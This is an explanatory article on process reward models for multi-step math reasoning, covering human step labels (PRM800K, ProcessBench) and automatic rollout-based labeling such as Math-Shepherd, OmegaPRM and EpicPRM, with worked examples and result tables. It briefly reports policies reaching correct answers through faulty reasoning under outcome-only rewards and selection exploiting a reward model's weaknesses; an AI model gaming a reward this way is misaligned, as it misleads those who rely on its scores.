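# Automatically labeled process reward models for multi-step reasoning

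## What is a process reward model, and why label its training steps by machine?

A process reward model is a neural network that scores each step of a language model's written reasoning. Like other reward models, it estimates the quality of output in place of a human grader. Early reward models for mathematics gave a single score to a finished solution. To learn to score steps, a network needs training examples in which individual steps are labeled right or wrong. People made the first of these labels by hand, but the work has since shifted to machines. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes more than a dozen automatic labeling methods and only one representative dataset labeled by hand.

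A small problem shows the difference between the two kinds of score. A school buys 5 boxes of 12 pens, gives 3 pens to each of 14 pupils and sells the rest at $2 apiece. How much does it take in? Suppose a language model answers like this:

1. 5 boxes of 12 pens make 60 pens.
2. 14 pupils with 3 pens each take 42 pens.
3. That leaves 60 − 42 = 28 pens.
4. Selling 28 pens at $2 each brings in $56.

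The third line is wrong because 60 − 42 is 18. The school actually takes in $36. Each line is a *step*, a segment of the solution (usually a line or paragraph) that gets its own label or score. A *prefix* is the problem together with the steps up to a given point. The *policy* is the language model that writes the solutions and may later be trained with reinforcement learning. The *reference answer* is the known correct result, here $36.

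An *outcome reward model* (ORM) gives the whole solution one score. Its training labels take almost no work to produce. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labeled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. For the pen problem, a good ORM would return a low score, perhaps 0.1, which wouldn't show where the error is. A *process reward model* (PRM) would score each of the four steps, perhaps 0.98, 0.96, 0.05 and 0.60. The fourth step's arithmetic is valid, since twice 28 is 56, but it rests on a false premise, so a careful annotator could defend either label.

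Some training setups don't use a reward model. Instead, a rule assigns a reward of 1 or 0 by comparing the final answer with the reference answer or by running a program against its tests. This is a *checked outcome reward*. Like the ORM's training labels, it gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, a weakness Cobbe and colleagues had already noted in those labels.

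### Picking solutions and training the policy

The simplest use of a reward model is to pick an answer. The policy writes N solutions to the same problem, and the one with the highest score is chosen. This is called *best-of-N*. An ORM's score can be used directly for ranking, but a PRM's step scores must first be combined into one number. Taking the minimum gives the pen solution 0.05, which treats a solution as only as good as its worst step. The product gives 0.028, which one can read as the probability that every step is correct. It slightly penalizes long solutions, because each extra factor below 1 lowers it. Using only the last step's score gives 0.60. That makes sense if the training labels mean "everything so far is correct", but if the PRM grades each step separately, the pen solution could be chosen despite its low-scoring step.

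Any such method has to beat *majority voting*, which needs no reward model. The policy again writes N solutions, and the most frequent final answer is selected. This is hard to beat when correct solutions agree and wrong ones give many different answers. Majority voting requires final answers that a program can compare, so it can't be used for proofs or essays.

The other use of a PRM is to train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy writes solutions, each receives a reward, and an update makes the tokens (word fragments) of the better solutions more probable and those of the worse ones less probable. The *advantage* measures how much better a solution or step is than expected. If the *value* of a prefix is the probability that a given model reaches the right answer from there, the advantage of a step is the change in value it causes. The third line of the pen solution has a strongly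 negative advantage. PPO (proximal policy optimization) estimates advantages with a second network, typically about as large as the policy, which learns to predict the remaining reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which drops that network and uses the average reward of a group of solutions to the same problem as the baseline. A solution with reward r gets the advantage (r − mean) / standard deviation, which applies to all its tokens. If one solution in four receives a reward of 1 and the others 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. With a PRM, GRPO normalizes all the step scores in the group in the same way, and each token receives the sum of the normalized scores from its own step to the end of the solution. Both algorithms clip the update, so that moving a token's probability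 more than a small fraction from its previous level does not improve the training objective further. Both also penalize drift from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning.

### Two experiments with human labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a natural-language task. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues had collected from human writers. Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve. The team measured final-answer error, which is the share of problems with a wrong result, and reasoning error, which is the share of solutions with a correct result in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

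To train the PRM, annotators read a model's solution next to the reference solution and marked the first major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct, and every step from it onward as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. For reinforcement learning, the team used expert iteration, which is simpler than PPO. They sampled 96 candidates, kept what the reward model ranked highest, fine-tuned the policy on it and repeated the process. The table gives Uesato and colleagues' main results. Where a reward model chose the answer, its scores weighted the votes.

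| How the policy learned | How it chose among 96 samples | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
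| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The best earlier results were 16.8% final-answer error and 14.0% reasoning error. The type of supervision hardly affected final-answer error, but it affected reasoning error a great deal in the first two rows. One policy trained only on final answers reduced a class of 30 boys to 3, repeated variations on that line many times, and still reached the correct total of 123 children.

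The PRM added surprisingly little over the ORM. The gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is well within the uncertainty from rater disagreement. Depending on whether one rater or both had to object to a step, the first figure ranges from 0.6% to 8.3% and the second from 0.5% to 6.5%. The ORM had also learned something close to step checking, though it was trained only on final-answer labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for a network than working out the answer, and they caution that this may hold only where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers, as in school arithmetic.

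*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), a larger OpenAI study first circulated in 2023, clearly favored step labels. It moved from GSM8K to the much harder MATH problems, and from just under ten thousand labels to PRM800K, a training set of about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The study did not train the policy with the reward models, and tested only how well each one picked from the policy's solutions. Given 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems, the PRM chose correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. Scoring each solution by the minimum of its step scores instead of their product lowered the PRM's figure only slightly, to 77.6%. The PRM also beat the ORM on recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry,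 physics and competition mathematics, by 72.9% to 63.8%.

For most of the dataset, labeling stopped at the first wrong step, both to limit cost and to keep the comparison between step labels and outcome labels fair. The two kinds of label carry the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

Lightman and colleagues point out that their main comparison is still confounded. The ORM was trained on a different set of solutions, roughly ten times larger, and PRM800K leaned heavily toward solutions with wrong answers. Separating these effects would have required far more human labels than they could afford, so they used their large PRM to label solutions for training a series of small reward models. When trained on identical solutions, the small models did better with step labels than with outcome labels at every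 dataset size. Part of the best-known case for human step supervision therefore already rests on a machine's labels, though that machine was trained on human ones.

The same goes for the study's figure on active learning, or choosing which examples to label. The annotators mostly saw "convincing" failures, solutions that the current PRM rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because each must contain a step that the PRM had misjudged. Lightman and colleagues estimate that selecting solutions this way makes labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. The estimate comes from the slopes of fitted lines in the small-scale experiments, where the large PRM supplied the labels. When they also retrained the selecting model between rounds, the process became unstable and brought no gain.

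Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two studies mainly to scale, because in their own data a small amount of step supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. That is plausible, but the studies used different problems and base models too. Both papers also recommend process supervision on safety grounds. Their results are now dated because they come from a 2022 model and GPT-4's base model, on problems that have since become much easier for language models.

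### ProcessBench

Best-of-N accuracy is an indirect test of a PRM because it also depends on the policy and doesn't check whether the PRM found the actual mistake. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2024) tests this directly, using 3,400 solutions by twelve models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The model being tested must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The twelve models break up their text very differently, so Zheng and colleagues first used one of them, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to re-divide all the solutions into steps of comparable size.

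Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics supplied the correct labels. Three of them read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined, and if no three agreed after that, the solution was discarded. About 30% of solutions were discarded over the whole process.

The benchmark's score is an F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the exact first error, and the share of flawless solutions that it passes. Math-Shepherd, an early PRM with machine-made labels, managed 32.4% and 91.7% on the GSM8K part. Its F1 there is

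2 × 32.4 × 91.7 / (32.4 + 91.7) = 47.9.

An ordinary average would have been 62. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies, and a model that approves every solution scores zero.

The annotations also show how often final-answer checks miss a wrong step. Among solutions with a right final answer, the annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH, a steep rise with difficulty. The solutions came from models of 2024 and earlier, so the rates may well differ for newer ones.

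### Why human labeling does not scale

The most obvious obstacle to human labeling is cost. ProcessBench is only a test set, yet each of its 3,400 solutions needed three experts who agreed. That took at least 10,200 expert readings, not counting the discarded solutions. Uesato and colleagues had a small budget, so they labeled only problems on which the majority vote had failed. They then discarded about a fifth of the data because some annotators agreed too poorly with the rest.

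Labeling steps by hand also takes people who are hard to find. When Uesato and colleagues recruited annotators for grade-school arithmetic, 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualification test, which required finding the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. Even experts struggle with harder problems. The doctoral-level annotators of ProcessBench hesitated so much when unsure of the right approach that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Even so, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions to Omni-MATH problems that made it into the benchmark. For problems beyond the annotators' own ability, labels would be worse or unavailable.

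Finally, the labels apply to particular solutions, and in PRM800K those all came from a single GPT-4-based model. Other models make different mistakes, but it is unclear how much this hurts. A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K did better on solutions from the twelve models in ProcessBench than the PRMs with machine-made labels that they tested. Reinforcement learning worsens the problem because the policy's solutions change during training. *DeepSeekMath* describes retraining the reward model on fresh samples from the updated policy because the old reward model may no longer suffice. With human labels, annotators would have to label a new batch of solutions each time.

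## How do rollouts turn a final answer into step labels?

Mathematics training sets usually include a reference answer for every problem. In *Math-Shepherd* (2024), Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues showed how to get step labels from those answers without human annotators, a method they first circulated in December 2023. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes the method as widely used but expensive and noisy.

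The method borrows from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to judge a position by simulating many continuations. If most simulations end in a win, the position is probably good. By analogy, Peiyi Wang and colleagues define the quality of a reasoning step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer".

A label made by Math-Shepherd's method estimates the value of a prefix, meaning how likely the model that writes the continuations is to reach the right answer from it. Human annotators had instead judged whether the step was correct. The two judgments usually agree, but they can differ when a model recovers from a mistake or fails to finish a sound start. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) notes that the literature uses the term PRM both for models that predict eventual success and for models that judge correctness.

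### The procedure

1. A model writes a solution, and a program splits it into steps.
2. For each step, a second model, the *completer*, receives the prefix ending with that step. It samples N continuations, each running through to a final answer. Such a continuation is a *rollout*.
3. A program compares the final answer of each rollout with the reference answer.
4. The matches become the step's label, in one of two ways.

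Let aᵢⱼ be the final answer of the j-th rollout from step i, and a* the reference answer. The two *rollout labels* are

hard label: yᵢ = 1 if aᵢⱼ = a* for at least one j, and 0 otherwise

soft label: yᵢ = (number of rollouts j with aᵢⱼ = a*) / N

The PRM then reads the solution and gives each step a score rᵢ between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between scores and labels, summed over the steps:

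L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

For a single step, this loss is lowest when rᵢ equals yᵢ. A PRM therefore learns to predict the share of rollouts that will succeed if it is trained on soft labels, or whether any of the N rollouts will succeed if it is trained on hard labels. An ORM uses the same loss with one label per solution.

Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels, mainly because they could represent "has potential" and "no potential" as two special tokens without changing the language model or its training code.

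### A worked example

A museum charges $12 per adult and half as much per child. A group of 4 adults and 10 children gets 25% off and then pays a $5 booking fee. What is the total? The reference answer is $86. The table shows a flawed six-step solution, with invented but realistic results for eight rollouts per step.

| Step | Rollouts reaching $86 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A child's ticket costs $6. | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 |
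| 2. Four adults pay $48. | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3. Ten children pay $60. | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4. Together that is $108. | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 5. With 25% off, they pay 25% of $108, which is $27. | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 6. With the booking fee, the total is $32. | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The fifth step gives the $27 discount as the discounted price. Seven of the eight rollouts continued from $27, but one corrected the mistake by subtracting $27 from $108. That success makes the hard label 1, so the hard labels place the first error at step 6, one step too late. The soft label of 0.125 at least indicates a problem at step 5.

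Soft labels can penalize a correct step for the completer's later mistakes. The first step is correct, but its label is 0.625 because the completer went wrong later in three of its eight attempts. Eight rollouts also give only a rough estimate. If the true value of a prefix is 0.5, the standard error of its soft label is about 0.18.

Labeling all six steps this way takes 48 rollouts. The last step already states an answer, so a program could check it directly, which would reduce the total to 40. An ORM's label would not require any rollouts.

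### The dataset and the accuracy of its labels

Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion- and a 13-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K and MATH training problems, then sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model. After they removed duplicates, about 170,000 solutions remained for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The completer, a mathematical language model called LLemma-7B, wrote eight rollouts from each step.

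Math-Shepherd's labels took around 30 million rollouts if its solutions had roughly as many steps as those in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*. In that paper, Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues (2024) independently developed nearly the same method and counted an average of 4.5 steps per GSM8K solution and 11 per MATH solution. Peiyi Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes a lot of computation but judge it much cheaper than human annotation. Later methods reduce the computation by searching for the first error instead of labeling every step.

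To check the labels' accuracy, the team labeled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and compared them with the hard labels. With four rollouts per step, 86% agreed when the completer was LLaMA2-70B and 85% when it was a 13-billion-parameter model. An older approach, which compares each step with the steps of a reference solution, reached at most 75.6%. The hard labels became less accurate with more than four rollouts, because a wrong step is labeled positive if even one rollout happens to reach the right answer. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones as the number of rollouts grew.

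The 86% figure is encouraging, but it doesn't describe the dataset that the team built, which used a much smaller completer with eight rollouts per step and consisted mostly of solutions to the harder MATH problems. The figure also comes from only 160 steps, so its margin of error is about five percentage points either way. Accuracy alone can also overstate how well a labeling method works. If 80% of the steps were correct, a method that labeled every step as correct would score 80%.

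The completer's labels matched the human ones markedly less well when Peiyi Wang and colleagues removed the questions behind the 160 steps from its training data. They conclude that a completer should train on questions before it labels solutions to them. That is easy for a fixed training set with known answers, but the result suggests that labels for unfamiliar problems will be worse.

### Choosing among 256 solutions

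For the main test, three policies each generated 256 solutions to every test problem, and a reward model picked one. The PRM ranked solutions by their lowest step score. It was trained on the same solutions as the ORM, which avoids a confound in Lightman and colleagues' main comparison. In the last column, the PRM scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer are added, and the answer with the highest total is chosen. MATH500 consists of the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues held out. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

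| Policy | Test set | Majority vote | ORM | PRM | Vote weighted by PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH500 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 45.2 |
| LLemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| LLemma-34B | MATH500 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH500 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

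The PRM beat both majority voting and the ORM in all six rows, though some margins are small. For DeepSeek-67B on MATH500, its 1.7-point lead over the ORM amounts to eight or nine problems. Weighting the votes by ORM scores gave 47.0% there, the same as the PRM without votes. For every policy, the PRM's lead over the ORM was larger on MATH500 than on GSM8K. Peiyi Wang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K solutions are short enough for an ORM to judge well.

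The PRM also did well on problems outside its training set. On a 33-question Hungarian school-leaving exam worth 100 points, LLemma-34B scored 46 with a single answer per question, 54 when an ORM selected from 256 solutions, and 63 when the PRM selected.

How much a PRM helps depends heavily on its size, and also on the policy. A 70-billion-parameter PRM helped a 7-billion-parameter policy a great deal, but a 7-billion-parameter PRM paired with a 70-billion-parameter policy did worse than majority voting. Even in the original study, the PRM's lead over majority voting on MATH500 disappeared after reinforcement learning changed the policy. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) used the released Math-Shepherd model to guide a step-by-step search by the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the results were worse than majority voting.

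### Did machine labels beat human labels?

Peiyi Wang and colleagues also report that their labels trained a better PRM than the human-labeled PRM800K did for picking among LLaMA2-70B's solutions to MATH500. They attribute this to having about four times as much data, and to PRM800K's solutions coming from a GPT-4 model, whose writing differs from that of the open models they tested. They acknowledge that this mismatch may make PRM800K unsuitable for their purposes, and that the effect of noise in their own labels is still unknown.

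*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) offers some independent support for the mismatch explanation. It reports that PRM800K was largely ineffective for Google's PaLM 2 models, and that even best-of-N selection exploited the weaknesses of a PRM trained on it. The paper hypothesizes that the cause was the difference between GPT-4's solutions and PaLM 2's, and it switched to rollout labels from its own model.

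Other evidence suggests that a PRM can still work when the policy changes. Zihan Wang and colleagues trained one on solutions by PaLM 2-S and used it to choose among GPT-3.5's solutions to GSM8K. Its accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 86.2% for majority voting. But GSM8K is an easy test set, and their PRM had learned from rollout labels.

The fairest comparisons of Math-Shepherd and PRM800K use a policy that didn't generate the solutions in either dataset. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) did this with Gemini Pro and Gemma 2 27B. PRMs trained on the two datasets scored almost the same on MATH500. With Gemini Pro, the scores were 67.2% for Math-Shepherd's labels and 67.6% for PRM800K's. With Gemma 2, they were 57.4% and 57.2%.

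In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Averaged over seven test sets, best-of-8 selection gave 64.3% with Math-Shepherd's labels and 64.9% with PRM800K. Majority voting beat both with 66.2%. But on ProcessBench, the average F1 was 28.9 for Math-Shepherd's labels and 56.5 for PRM800K. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data passed 95.0% of the flawless solutions but located the first error in 4.0% of the flawed ones.

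Math-Shepherd's labels therefore seem about as useful as human labels for picking answers, but far less useful for finding mistakes. The original claim is based only on answer selection, so it gives little reason to think the labels themselves are better.

### Soft labels and how to combine the scores

Zihan Wang and colleagues call their version MiPS, for model-induced process supervision. They trained the PRM to predict the soft label directly. They used the same model to write the solutions and to act as the completer, which they consider the hardest case because a stronger completer would make fewer mistakes. For GSM8K they sampled 32 solutions per problem and 32 rollouts per step, and for MATH they sampled eight of each.

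The resulting PRM improved accuracy over an ORM by 0.67 points on GSM8K and 4.16 points on MATH. The ORM trained on extra solutions to make up for having only one label per solution. On MATH, both reward models still did worse than majority voting. Zihan Wang and colleagues think this is probably because they could only train the smaller PaLM 2-S as a reward model, while the solutions came from the larger PaLM 2-L. This explanation fits the trouble Math-Shepherd's small PRM had with a large policy.

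Their main contribution concerns how to turn step scores into one score per solution. They argue that soft labels underestimate sound steps because the completer sometimes fails from a sound prefix. This is a problem when the lowest step score is used as the solution's score, a method that worked well with human labels. In the museum example, even a flawless solution with the same first step would have a minimum label of at most 0.625. Hard labels err in the other direction, because a single success counts as much as eight. Soft labels should therefore suit methods that emphasize high scores, and hard labels should suit methods that emphasize low ones.

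To test this, Zihan Wang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on GSM8K with three 7-billion-parameter models, two of which had extra training on the MetaMath problem set. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Label and ranking method | Llemma | Llemma with MetaMath | Mistral with MetaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label, highest step score | 54.7 | 72.4 | 80.3 |
| Soft label, lowest step score | 51.2 | 70.1 | 77.8 |
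| Hard label, highest step score | 50.2 | 68.9 | 78.1 |
| Hard label, lowest step score | 52.4 | 70.8 | 79.2 |

All three models show the predicted pattern, and soft labels with the highest score beat Math-Shepherd's combination by 1.1 to 2.3 points. Peiyi Wang and colleagues may have seen no substantial difference between PRMs trained on the two kinds of label because they ranked solutions by the lowest score. The gap in the table is at most 1.4 points with that method. Zhang and colleagues, who multiplied the step scores, also found little difference when they trained on unfiltered rollout labels. Their PRMs averaged an F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench with either kind of label.

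Ranking solutions by their highest step score could let one strong early step rescue a solution that later goes wrong. Zihan Wang and colleagues found that early steps rarely decided the outcome, because they usually got lower scores than late ones. The early scores were also less reliable. When the researchers combined the scores of only the last few steps, accuracy at first rose as they included more steps, but in most experiments it fell once they included the early ones. A completer has more work left after an early step, and so more chances to fail for reasons unrelated to that step.

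The last step's score alone picked better answers than the ORM, even though both predict whether the final answer is right. Zihan Wang and colleagues suspect that training on many partial solutions helps the network generalize. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* also got the best results from a PRM trained on rollout labels by using only the last step's score, rather than the product or minimum of all the step scores.

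## How can the first error be found with fewer rollouts?

Math-Shepherd runs rollouts from every step of a solution, but finding the first error is enough to label all the steps. Uesato and colleagues' annotators only had to find that error. In June 2024, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, by Liangchen Luo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced OmegaPRM, which needs fewer rollouts because it searches for the first error directly and reuses its rollouts.

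### Binary search

Take a solution of 16 steps with a wrong final answer and its first error in step 11. OmegaPRM samples eight rollouts from the middle of the solution. If at least one reaches the reference answer, the search moves to the second half. If none does, it moves to the first half. It then repeats the test on the half that remains:

1. From step 8, some rollouts succeed, so the error lies in steps 9 to 16.
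2. From step 12, none succeed, which leaves steps 9 to 12.
3. From step 10, some succeed, which leaves steps 11 and 12.
4. From step 11, none succeed, so step 11 is the first error.

With eight rollouts per test, a binary search over a 16-step solution takes four tests, or 32 rollouts, while testing every step takes 128. For M steps and k rollouts per test, binary search reduces the number of rollouts from kM to about k log₂ M. The reduction is greater for longer solutions, since 64 steps need six tests instead of 64, while four steps need two instead of four.

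OmegaPRM splits solutions without regard to line breaks, so a piece can start or end in the middle of a sentence. Luo and colleagues aimed for about 16 pieces per solution, and the search stops when the remaining piece is shorter than a sixteenth of the average solution. They found many of Math-Shepherd's rule-based steps incoherent anyway, and they suspect that a PRM doesn't need neatly divided steps.

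### When a test misleads the search

Binary search works only if the tests are reliable, which Luo and colleagues assume. This means that a prefix containing an error never leads to the right answer, and that a prefix without one leads there in at least one of the eight rollouts.

Suppose instead that step 7 drops a minus sign, and that one of the eight rollouts from step 8 repairs it. The search then rules out steps 1 to 8, including the mistake, and moves to steps 9 to 16. Its tests at steps 12, 10 and 9 all fail, so it reports step 9 as the first error and labels steps 7 and 8 correct. This can happen even if the completer rarely repairs mistakes. If only 10% of rollouts repair this one, the chance that at least one of eight does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.

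The opposite failure happens on hard problems. If a correct prefix leads to the right answer in only 10% of rollouts, all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time, and the search then looks for an error among steps that are all correct.

A single success is also weak evidence that a step is sound, yet binary search treats a step with one success the same as a step with several. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats the number of successful rollouts as a binomial count and shows that the more of a passed step's rollouts succeed, the less likely the step is to be unreliable. For example, if every success rate is equally likely beforehand, a step that passes with one success in eight rollouts has a 70% chance of having a true success rate below a quarter. With four successes in eight, that chance is about 5%.

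Luo and colleagues reduced both kinds of failure by sampling 32 solutions to each of 12,000 MATH training problems and dropping the problems with all 32 right or all 32 wrong. They also trained their PRM on soft labels, even though the search uses the any-success rule. On a small test set of individual steps, the PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% correctly, compared with 63.3% for the one trained on hard labels.

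### Reusing rollouts in a tree

Plain binary search discards its rollouts after counting the successes. OmegaPRM keeps them because each failed rollout completes a new solution with a wrong answer, which it can also search for its first error. The solutions to a problem form a tree that branches where rollouts diverge from a shared prefix.

Each node s of the tree is a prefix. It stores the rollouts sampled from that prefix, the number of times the algorithm has picked the node, N(s), and the share of its rollouts that succeeded, MC(s). Each rollout r also has a selection score:

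Q(s, r) = α^(1 − MC(s)) · β^(len(r)/L)

Here len(r) is the rollout's length in tokens, and Luo and colleagues set α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500. An exploration term favors nodes that the algorithm has rarely picked:

U(s) = c · √(Σᵢ N(sᵢ)) / (1 + N(s)), with c = 0.125

The sum runs over all nodes. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks the rollout with the highest Q + U from a pool. The pool contains only rollouts from nodes where some rollouts succeeded and others failed.
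2. It runs a binary search for the first error in that rollout.
3. Each tested position before the error becomes a new node, and new rollouts from nodes with mixed results join the pool.
4. It updates the counts and scores.

It stops after 100 searches per problem, or earlier if the pool is empty.

Q is higher for wrong answers that follow promising prefixes. A 300-token rollout has a Q of 0.86 if seven of the eight rollouts from its prefix succeeded, and 0.51 if only one did. At 1,000 tokens, the rollout from the promising prefix would have a Q of 0.74. The exploration term can reverse the order. Suppose the algorithm has made 16 picks, four from the promising prefix and none from the weak one. With the exploration term added, the 300-token rollout from the promising prefix totals 0.96 and the one from the weak prefix totals 1.01, so the algorithm picks the second next.

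Luo and colleagues modeled this preference on PRM800K, for which OpenAI's annotators labeled "convincing" wrong answers. When the policy usually succeeds from a prefix, a failed rollout probably contains a mistake that the policy could have avoided. Luo and colleagues expect a PRM to be more useful if it recognizes such mistakes.

### The 75-fold saving

With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues obtained 200,000 data points by labeling every step and 15 million by using OmegaPRM, which they call a 75-fold improvement in efficiency. They trained their PRM on a random tenth of the larger set, or 1.5 million labels.

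Binary search alone can explain only a small part of that. On a 16-step solution, it saves a factor of four. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured its effect on 800 flawed solutions from a dataset that averages ten steps per solution. Binary search generated 45% fewer tokens than checking steps in order until the first failure, a saving of a factor of 1.8.

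Reusing rollouts doesn't obviously explain the rest of the reported gain. The policy doesn't have to generate a new solution for each search, but the search still needs about four tests of eight rollouts each. If the step-by-step method also used eight rollouts per label, its 200,000 labels took 1.6 million rollouts. OmegaPRM would then have produced more than nine labels per rollout, whereas a binary search over 16 pieces yields at most 16 labels from about 32 rollouts. Luo and colleagues give no breakdown, and the two totals may not count the same thing. At these solution lengths, the search procedure itself supports a roughly two- to fourfold saving in rollouts per solution.

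### How much the reward model added

With an ordinary majority vote over 64 samples, Gemini Pro solved 67.2% of MATH500 problems. Weighting the votes by OmegaPRM's scores raised this to 69.4%. OmegaPRM's best-known result is a rise from 51% to 69.4%, but the 51% comes from a single sample per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in each of the paper's four settings.

| Policy and test set | Single sample | Majority vote | Vote weighted by OmegaPRM | Added by the PRM |
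|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, MATH500 | 51 | 67.2 | 69.4 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B, MATH500 | 42.3 | 54.7 | 58.2 | 3.5 |
| Gemini Pro, GSM8K | 86.4 | 92.7 | 93.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B, GSM8K | 74.0 | 90.6 | 92.2 | 1.6 |

For Gemini Pro on MATH500, voting accounts for about 16 of the 18 points. The PRM adds 2.2 points, or 11 problems out of 500, which is still more than the PRM800K or Math-Shepherd data added. A PRM trained on step-by-step rollout labels from the same Gemini model didn't improve on the majority vote. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from OmegaPRM's choice of solutions and how much from the size of its dataset, which was probably much larger than the step-by-step one.

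### Varying the number of rollouts

Sun and colleagues' own method, EpicPRM, adjusts the number of rollouts to the difficulty of the problem, starting with 16 and adding more until at least ten succeed. In 22,000 flawed solutions, the first error tended to come earlier on harder problems, so EpicPRM runs its first test a quarter of the way through the solution on hard problems and three quarters of the way through on easy ones, instead of at the midpoint. The table shows what it took to label the 800 flawed solutions.

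| Search method | Tests | Rollouts | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in order | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary search | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| EpicPRM | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

EpicPRM generated 64% fewer tokens than checking steps in order and 36% fewer than binary search. Nearly all of its advantage over binary search comes from sampling fewer rollouts per test, since moving the starting point saved only 81 tests. However, both baselines used a fixed 48 rollouts per test. EpicPRM averaged about 28, still more than three times OmegaPRM's eight.

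The extra rollouts allow a stricter test. EpicPRM divides the success rate after a step by the success rate from the bare problem, and counts the step as correct only if the ratio exceeds 0.5. If the completer solves a problem 60% of the time from the start but only 12% of the time after a step, the ratio is 0.2 and the step counts as wrong. With 16 rollouts, the any-success rule would pass that step 87% of the time. Sun and colleagues chose the threshold after examining 1,000 human-labeled steps from PRM800K, but they lacked the resources to test how other thresholds affect the data.

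Labeling 50,000 steps took about 260 hours on four A100 GPUs. A 1.5-billion-parameter PRM trained on those steps averaged an F1 of 35.5 on ProcessBench. The same base model scored 26.6 when trained on Math-Shepherd's data and 41.1 when trained on PRM800K. In best-of-128 selection on MATH500, the PRM trained on the new labels beat the one trained on PRM800K for two of three policies and came within half a point of it for the third. Better labels can evidently make up for a much smaller dataset, though the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels was still better at locating errors.

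In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) vary the number of rollouts from step to step. Their adaptive Monte Carlo search starts with six rollouts per step and adds more, up to a total of 32, while the estimated success rate is still uncertain. A success rate near 0.5 takes more samples to estimate precisely than one near 0 or 1, so steps with success rates between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, while those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven.

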